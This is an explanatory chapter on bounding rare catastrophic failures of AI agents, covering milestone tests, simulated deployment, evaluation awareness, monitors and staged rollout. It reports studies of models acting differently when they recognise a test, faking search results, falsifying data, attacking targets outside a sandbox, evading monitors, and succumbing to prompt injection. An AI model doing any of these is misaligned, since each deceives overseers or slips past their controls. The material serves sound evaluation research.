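Someone who wants an agent to complete a dangerous task can let it try many times, so Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask what a clean record at every milestone implies about a whole series of attempts. The answer depends on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails.

Their model is a chain of k milestones. The agent attempts one milestone at a time and passes milestone i with probability pᵢ. Checkpoints divide the chain into segments, and a failed attempt sends the agent back to the start of its current segment. If the whole chain is one segment, the agent loses all its progress, which the researchers call full reset. If every milestone is its own segment, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed.

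Suppose an agent must pass four milestones in order, has a 1% chance of passing the next one on each attempt, and makes 1,000 attempts. If every failure sends it back to the start (full reset), it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of completing the chain is about 1 in 100,000. If it keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and the chance is 99%.

The general bound comes from counting the ways in which the agent could finish. Under full reset, the four successive passes must end at the fourth attempt, the fifth, or any later one up to the last attempt, B. That gives B − 3 possibilities, each with a probability of at most p₁p₂p₃p₄. With checkpoints, the evaluators choose a set A of segments before testing. If A contains a segments, the chance of completing the chain within B attempts is at most

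C_A(B) × ∏ pᵢ, where C_A(B) = C(B − k + a, a).

The product covers the milestones in the chosen segments, and C(n, i) is the number of combinations, as before. Evaluators can leave out a short segment that the agent would almost certainly complete given enough attempts, and focus their tests on the longer ones.

The researchers applied this to the clean record from the four-milestone task. If the four probabilities are equal, the largest value consistent with 40 clean tests at 97.5% confidence is

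1 − 0.025^(1/40) = 8.8%.

Unequal probabilities that fit the record equally well have a smaller product than equal ones, so the product is at most 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. Bounding each milestone separately gives a much higher result. Ten clean tests of one milestone give a 97.5% bound of 31%, and multiplying four of those bounds gives about 1 in 110. The joint bound is lower because four milestones that each had a 31% chance would almost never produce 40 clean tests.

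| What an unsuccessful attempt erases | C_A(B) for four milestones | Most attempts that keep the risk at or below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| All progress | B − 3 | 169, or 185 with a computer-assisted bound |
| Nothing | B(B − 1)(B − 2)(B − 3)/24 | 10 |

The figure of 10 comes from an exact calculation; the simple formula would allow only 9. Under full reset, the computer-assisted bound is better than the formula's because the formula counts some finishes that can't happen. For example, an agent that fails at the third milestone has used three attempts and must start again.

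The difference grows with the number of attempts. To show that an agent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a four-milestone chain in a million attempts, evaluators would need about 1,200 clean tests under full reset, or about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress.

If the file agent starts every task as a fresh copy with its original permissions, a chain of bad steps has to happen within one task. If it keeps notes or newly granted permissions between tasks, it can complete the chain over several tasks. Clearing both after each task could therefore lower the risk far more than extra testing would, but it doesn't help if a single mistake is enough to delete the data.

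#### A hidden condition shared by every stage

The bound assumes that the agent can reach the failure only by passing the milestones in a fixed order. It also assumes that the agent's chance of passing a milestone never exceeds the tested value, whatever has happened before. An average success rate at each milestone doesn't guarantee this. Among other things, the prepared states must resemble the ones the agent will reach in use.

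Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show why with a two-milestone chain in which the agent keeps its progress. Every attempt succeeds in the fraction r of series where a hidden condition is present, and every attempt fails in the rest. A test of either milestone from a fresh start therefore succeeds with probability r. Multiplying the two rates gives r² as the chance of passing both milestones in two attempts, but the true chance is r, because an agent that passes the first milestone will always pass the second.

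The error grows with the number of stages. Suppose 5% of the company's computers mistakenly give the file agent administrator access. The agent always takes four dangerous steps on those computers and can't take any of them on the rest. If each step is tested separately on random computers, it succeeds 5% of the time. Multiplying the four rates gives 1 in 160,000, but the agent completes all four steps on 1 computer in 20, which is 8,000 times as often.

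Forty clean tests wouldn't rule this out. All 40 would still be clean 13% of the time if each used a different random computer, and 95% of the time if they all used the same one. Even with different computers, the tests would all check for the same condition, so at 97.5% confidence, 40 clean results could show only that it affects at most 8.8% of computers. Testing four milestones would provide no more evidence than testing one milestone 40 times.

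Splitting avoids this error if the saved states include the hidden condition. In the same example, only runs on the faulty computers would survive the first stage. The testers would restart them with administrator access still in place, and every copy would pass the remaining stages. The estimate would be 5% × 100% × 100% × 100% = 5%, which is correct. If the testers instead restored only the files and conversation and restarted each copy on a random computer, they would get 1 in 160,000 again.

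A milestone test can include the same check by starting later stages from states that the agent reached itself, but this requires at least one run that passed the earlier stages. If no run passes the first milestone, evaluators must prepare the later states themselves. They then can't use the agent's own runs to check whether success at one stage makes success at the next more likely.

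## From simulated runs to deployment

Even if the file agent's million real tasks are exactly like its 1,000 clean simulated runs, the 95% bound of 0.30% allows up to about 3,000 deletions.

### How large a test a deployment needs

To be 95% confident of at least a 95% chance of no deletions in a million tasks, the company needs the roughly 60 million clean runs calculated earlier. For a deployment of N tasks, the number of clean runs needed is

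n = N × ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58N.

The test needs 58 simulated runs for every real task, whatever the size of the deployment. The company's 1,000 runs are therefore enough for a deployment of 17 tasks. A deployment of a million tasks would need 58 million runs, which at ten minutes each would take about 1,100 years of computer time and cost 58 times as much as the deployment itself. Even if the company accepted a 50% chance of a deletion, it would still need 4.3 simulated runs for every real task.

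### What the bound assumes

Even 58 million clean runs would bound the risk only in the simulation. The table lists the assumptions needed to apply the bound to real use, with an example of how each could fail for the file agent. We treat the runs as independent throughout.

| Assumption | How it might fail | 95% bound after 1,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| Test scenarios match real tasks | 2% of real tasks are unlike any scenario | 2.3% |
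| The simulator behaves like the real server | Half of all deletions follow a kind of timeout that it never produces | 0.60% |
| The model and its tools stay the same | An update triples the failure rate | 0.90% |
| Users don't adapt | An attacker chooses the tasks | No bound |
| The agent behaves the same when it recognises a test | It recognises 99% of the runs as tests and deletes nothing in them | 26% |
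| The judge notices every failure | It misses half of them | 0.60% |

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues needed a similar assumption for milestone tests, and they point out that their audit doesn't check it, so testers have to look for evidence for it elsewhere.

### Real tasks and real users

A clean record limits the failure rate only for tasks like those in the test. Kaur shows that without some assumption linking test tasks to real ones, it puts no limit at all on failures in use, because every failure could come from a kind of task that the test almost never includes. If a share u of real tasks is unlike anything in the test and the rest match it, the bound is

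(1 − u) × 0.30% + u.

With u at 2%, no number of further runs can bring the bound below 2%.

Kaur also measured how far two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, are from 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. But most of the real queries were ordinary, so the benchmarks may still be close to what attackers write. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this.

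One remedy is to build the test from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI does this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies as their forecast of the rate after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

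Most forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a rate changed by at least half between models, the method predicted the direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests on deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, assuming each rate would be unchanged from the previous model worked about as well on average.

Outside testers can try this with public conversations. With WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent ChatGPT data. Neither set closely matches the file agent's work. OpenAI's data, for example, left out business accounts, coding agents and any conversation with an attached file. The company deploying the agent could instead write scenarios from its own IT support tickets.

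Sample size also limits what real data can show. Williams and colleagues also searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their search would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten such kinds. Under those assumptions, the search could rule out only new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000. A file agent with an unnoticed fault at that rate would delete production data about 29 times in a million tasks. The researchers acknowledge that a catastrophe occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. In comparing the two approaches, OpenAI prefers traditional targeted tests for rare, severe risks.

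Users also react to the agent. Employees who have watched it succeed may give it bigger jobs or stop reading its requests for confirmation. Attackers can change their approach after each failed attempt, but the misuse forecasts by Jones and colleagues cover only attackers who make many attempts without adapting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which the security company Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material that the model would read. The estimated chance of at least one successful attack in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A failure rate averaged over ordinary tasks doesn't limit what an attacker can achieve, because the attacker can keep repeating whichever task works best.

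### The simulator

Williams and colleagues found a way to separate simulator errors from changes in what users ask. They had GPT-5.4 redo replies in its own past conversations and compared the results with its real behaviour. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any systematic difference had to come from the simulated environment.

This caused most of the largest errors. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to have run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. With a perfect environment, the largest error for any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. A 21-fold error would raise the file agent's 0.30% to about 6%.

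Simulating tools is harder than simulating a chat. Letting an untested agent act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so the researchers had a second language model generate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network access. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had them all, about the same as guessing. In the later test of Astra, the figure was 42.6%.

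These results show that a typical simulated run looks real, but a deletion may depend on something unusual, such as a full disk or a dropped connection. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour. A simulator whose tools always work could therefore leave out the runs that matter most.

### Updates

Failure rates can rise or fall a lot from one model to the next. In Williams and colleagues' data, hateful output rose from 11.4 cases per 100,000 replies with GPT-5 to 38.0 with GPT-5.1, fell to 17.8 with GPT-5.2 and rose to 39.0 with GPT-5.4. Rates for a single model also varied over time, partly because OpenAI was changing the instructions it gave the model. OpenAI later found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks.

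The tools change too. Rabanser and colleagues point out that deployed agents face updated interfaces and new data formats, and that some agents fail when a database returns its columns in a different order. After any such change, the file agent's 1,000 runs come from an earlier system. The company can keep counting them only if it has a reason to think the change didn't affect deletions.

### When the agent recognises a test

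Language models can often tell a test from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts. Given one test transcript and one real one, the models ranked the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Models can spot some tests much more easily than others. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. For tests rebuilt from real conversations, the rate was much closer to that for real use. Rebuilding tests this way has limits for catastrophic risks. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026)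 notes that models may reasonably suspect a test whenever they get a task that nobody would yet give them in real life.

Suppose the file agent never deletes anything when it recognises a test, and behaves normally otherwise. Only the unrecognised runs count as evidence. If it recognises 9.6% of the runs, 904 remain and the bound rises only to 0.33%. If it recognises 99%, ten remain and the bound is 26%.

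Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. The true share could be higher, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes about its own measurements. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in all six models it studied, simple classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activations.

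The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being tested, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a "compliance gap" above 1%, and another study that found voiced awareness had little effect. These results are only mildly reassuring about rare disasters, because a 1% difference would amount to 10,000 of the file agent's tasks.

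An agent might also behave worse in a test if it believes that nothing real is at stake. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which the internet seemed to be accidentally reachable. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, but the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its behaviour. Apollo Research, another outside tester, found that Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one task. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it was set to reason. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

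### The judge

A person or program has to judge whether each run failed. If this judge catches a share s of failures, the zero-failure bound becomes about 3/(ns). Testers can estimate s by planting deletions. If the judge catches all 20 planted deletions, s is at least 86% with 95% confidence, and the file agent's bound rises to 0.35%. Both limits hold together with at least 90% confidence.

False alarms cause a different problem. If the judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless runs, the share of all runs that it flags is

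sp + f(1 − p).

If the false-alarm rate f is one in 1,000 and the deletion rate p is one in a million, a million runs produce about 1,000 false alarms and one real deletion. The total number of flags is almost the same as it would be with no deletions. Reviewers who check a random 100 flags have a 10% chance of seeing the real one, so they need to check all the flags to be sure of finding it.

A bound from simulated runs can depend heavily on how well the monitor detects the behaviour, as OpenAI's simulation of Astra shows. The company replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks and had a monitor rate the model's behaviour from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 flags at level 3, which includes deleting cloud data without asking, and none at level 4, which means that the action was part of a broader misaligned plan. If the tasks were independent and the monitor would have caught every case, the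 95% upper bound on the rate of level-4 behaviour is about 55 per million tasks. OpenAI says that every level-4 flag so far has been a false alarm or a response to a planted example, so nobody has measured how well the monitor catches real cases.

The monitor relies partly on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating information, and that it could sometimes evade monitors when told to. A monitor that worked well on an older model may therefore miss more on a newer one. This is less of a problem for the file agent's testers, because they can compare the disk before and after each run.

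### Doubt that more runs can't remove

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the simulation is misleading and the agent deletes production data in one of every 1,000 real tasks, and that otherwise it never does. The expected number of deletions in a million tasks is then 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. A billion clean runs of the same simulation wouldn't lower that figure, because the runs would be clean whether or not the simulation is misleading.

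Because the tasks share a cause, there is a 99% chance of no deletions and a 1% chance of about 1,000. A company deciding whether to go ahead needs to see both cases, not the average. The average failure probability is 1 in 100,000, and putting that into 1 − (1 − p)^N wrongly gives a near certainty of at least one deletion, because the formula assumes that tasks fail independently.

A clean record can even increase the testers' doubt that the simulation is faithful. If they had expected a faithful simulation to produce at least one deletion with 90% probability, then seeing none should raise that doubt from 1% to about 9%.

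A 1% doubt is not excessive. After seeing the real results, Williams and colleagues found that they had entered one of their 20 comparison rates as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, and that another comparison had a programming error. They corrected and reported both. In its report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests.

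Reducing this doubt requires a different kind of evidence. The file agent's testers could replay tasks that an earlier agent did on the real server and check whether the simulation reproduces what happened, including any mistakes.

### Staged deployment as evidence

The company can also start with a small number of real tasks and monitor them closely. These runs are better evidence than simulated ones because the tasks, the server and the users are real. OpenAI began with a restricted internal deployment of Astra, monitored all its tool use, and had staff on call who could stop its work.

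After n real tasks without a deletion, the 95% bound on the deletion rate is again about 3/n, so the next m tasks could cause up to about 3m/n deletions on average. If the company doubles the total number of tasks at each stage, this limit is about three deletions per stage. If it runs another 10,000 tasks after the first 1,000, the limit is about 30.

The company can recompute the bound after every clean stage without weakening the 95% guarantee, as long as it stops at the first deletion. For any true failure rate, there is a first stage at which the bound would fall below the true rate, and the agent has at most a 5% chance of getting through that stage without a deletion. Later bounds add no further chance of error, because the company computes them only if the agent has already done so.

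Early stages can still mislead. The first users may be careful volunteers with easy tasks, and the agent may behave differently if it can tell that it is being watched. Some failures also go unnoticed for a long time. If the agent deletes tax records that nobody opens until the next audit, the company will count that task as free of failures for months.

Stopping early limits the number of failures but doesn't prevent the first. If an agent deletes production data once in 1,000 tasks, stopping it at the first deletion means one deletion instead of the roughly 1,000 expected over a million tasks. If the agent handles 5,000 tasks a day and nobody notices for a day, there will be about five more. Staging doesn't change the chance of at least one deletion, so if a single deletion could ruin the company, stopping after the first may be too late.

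The company can get around this for some failures by making them reversible. If the server keeps every deleted file for 30 days, a file is permanently lost only if the agent wrongly deletes it and nobody notices within that time. The testers can then count each wrong deletion as a failure when they compute the bound, even though the company lost nothing. This doesn't work if the agent emails a confidential file to a stranger. To prevent that, the company has to restrict what the agent can send, and it has to do so before the agent starts its first real task.
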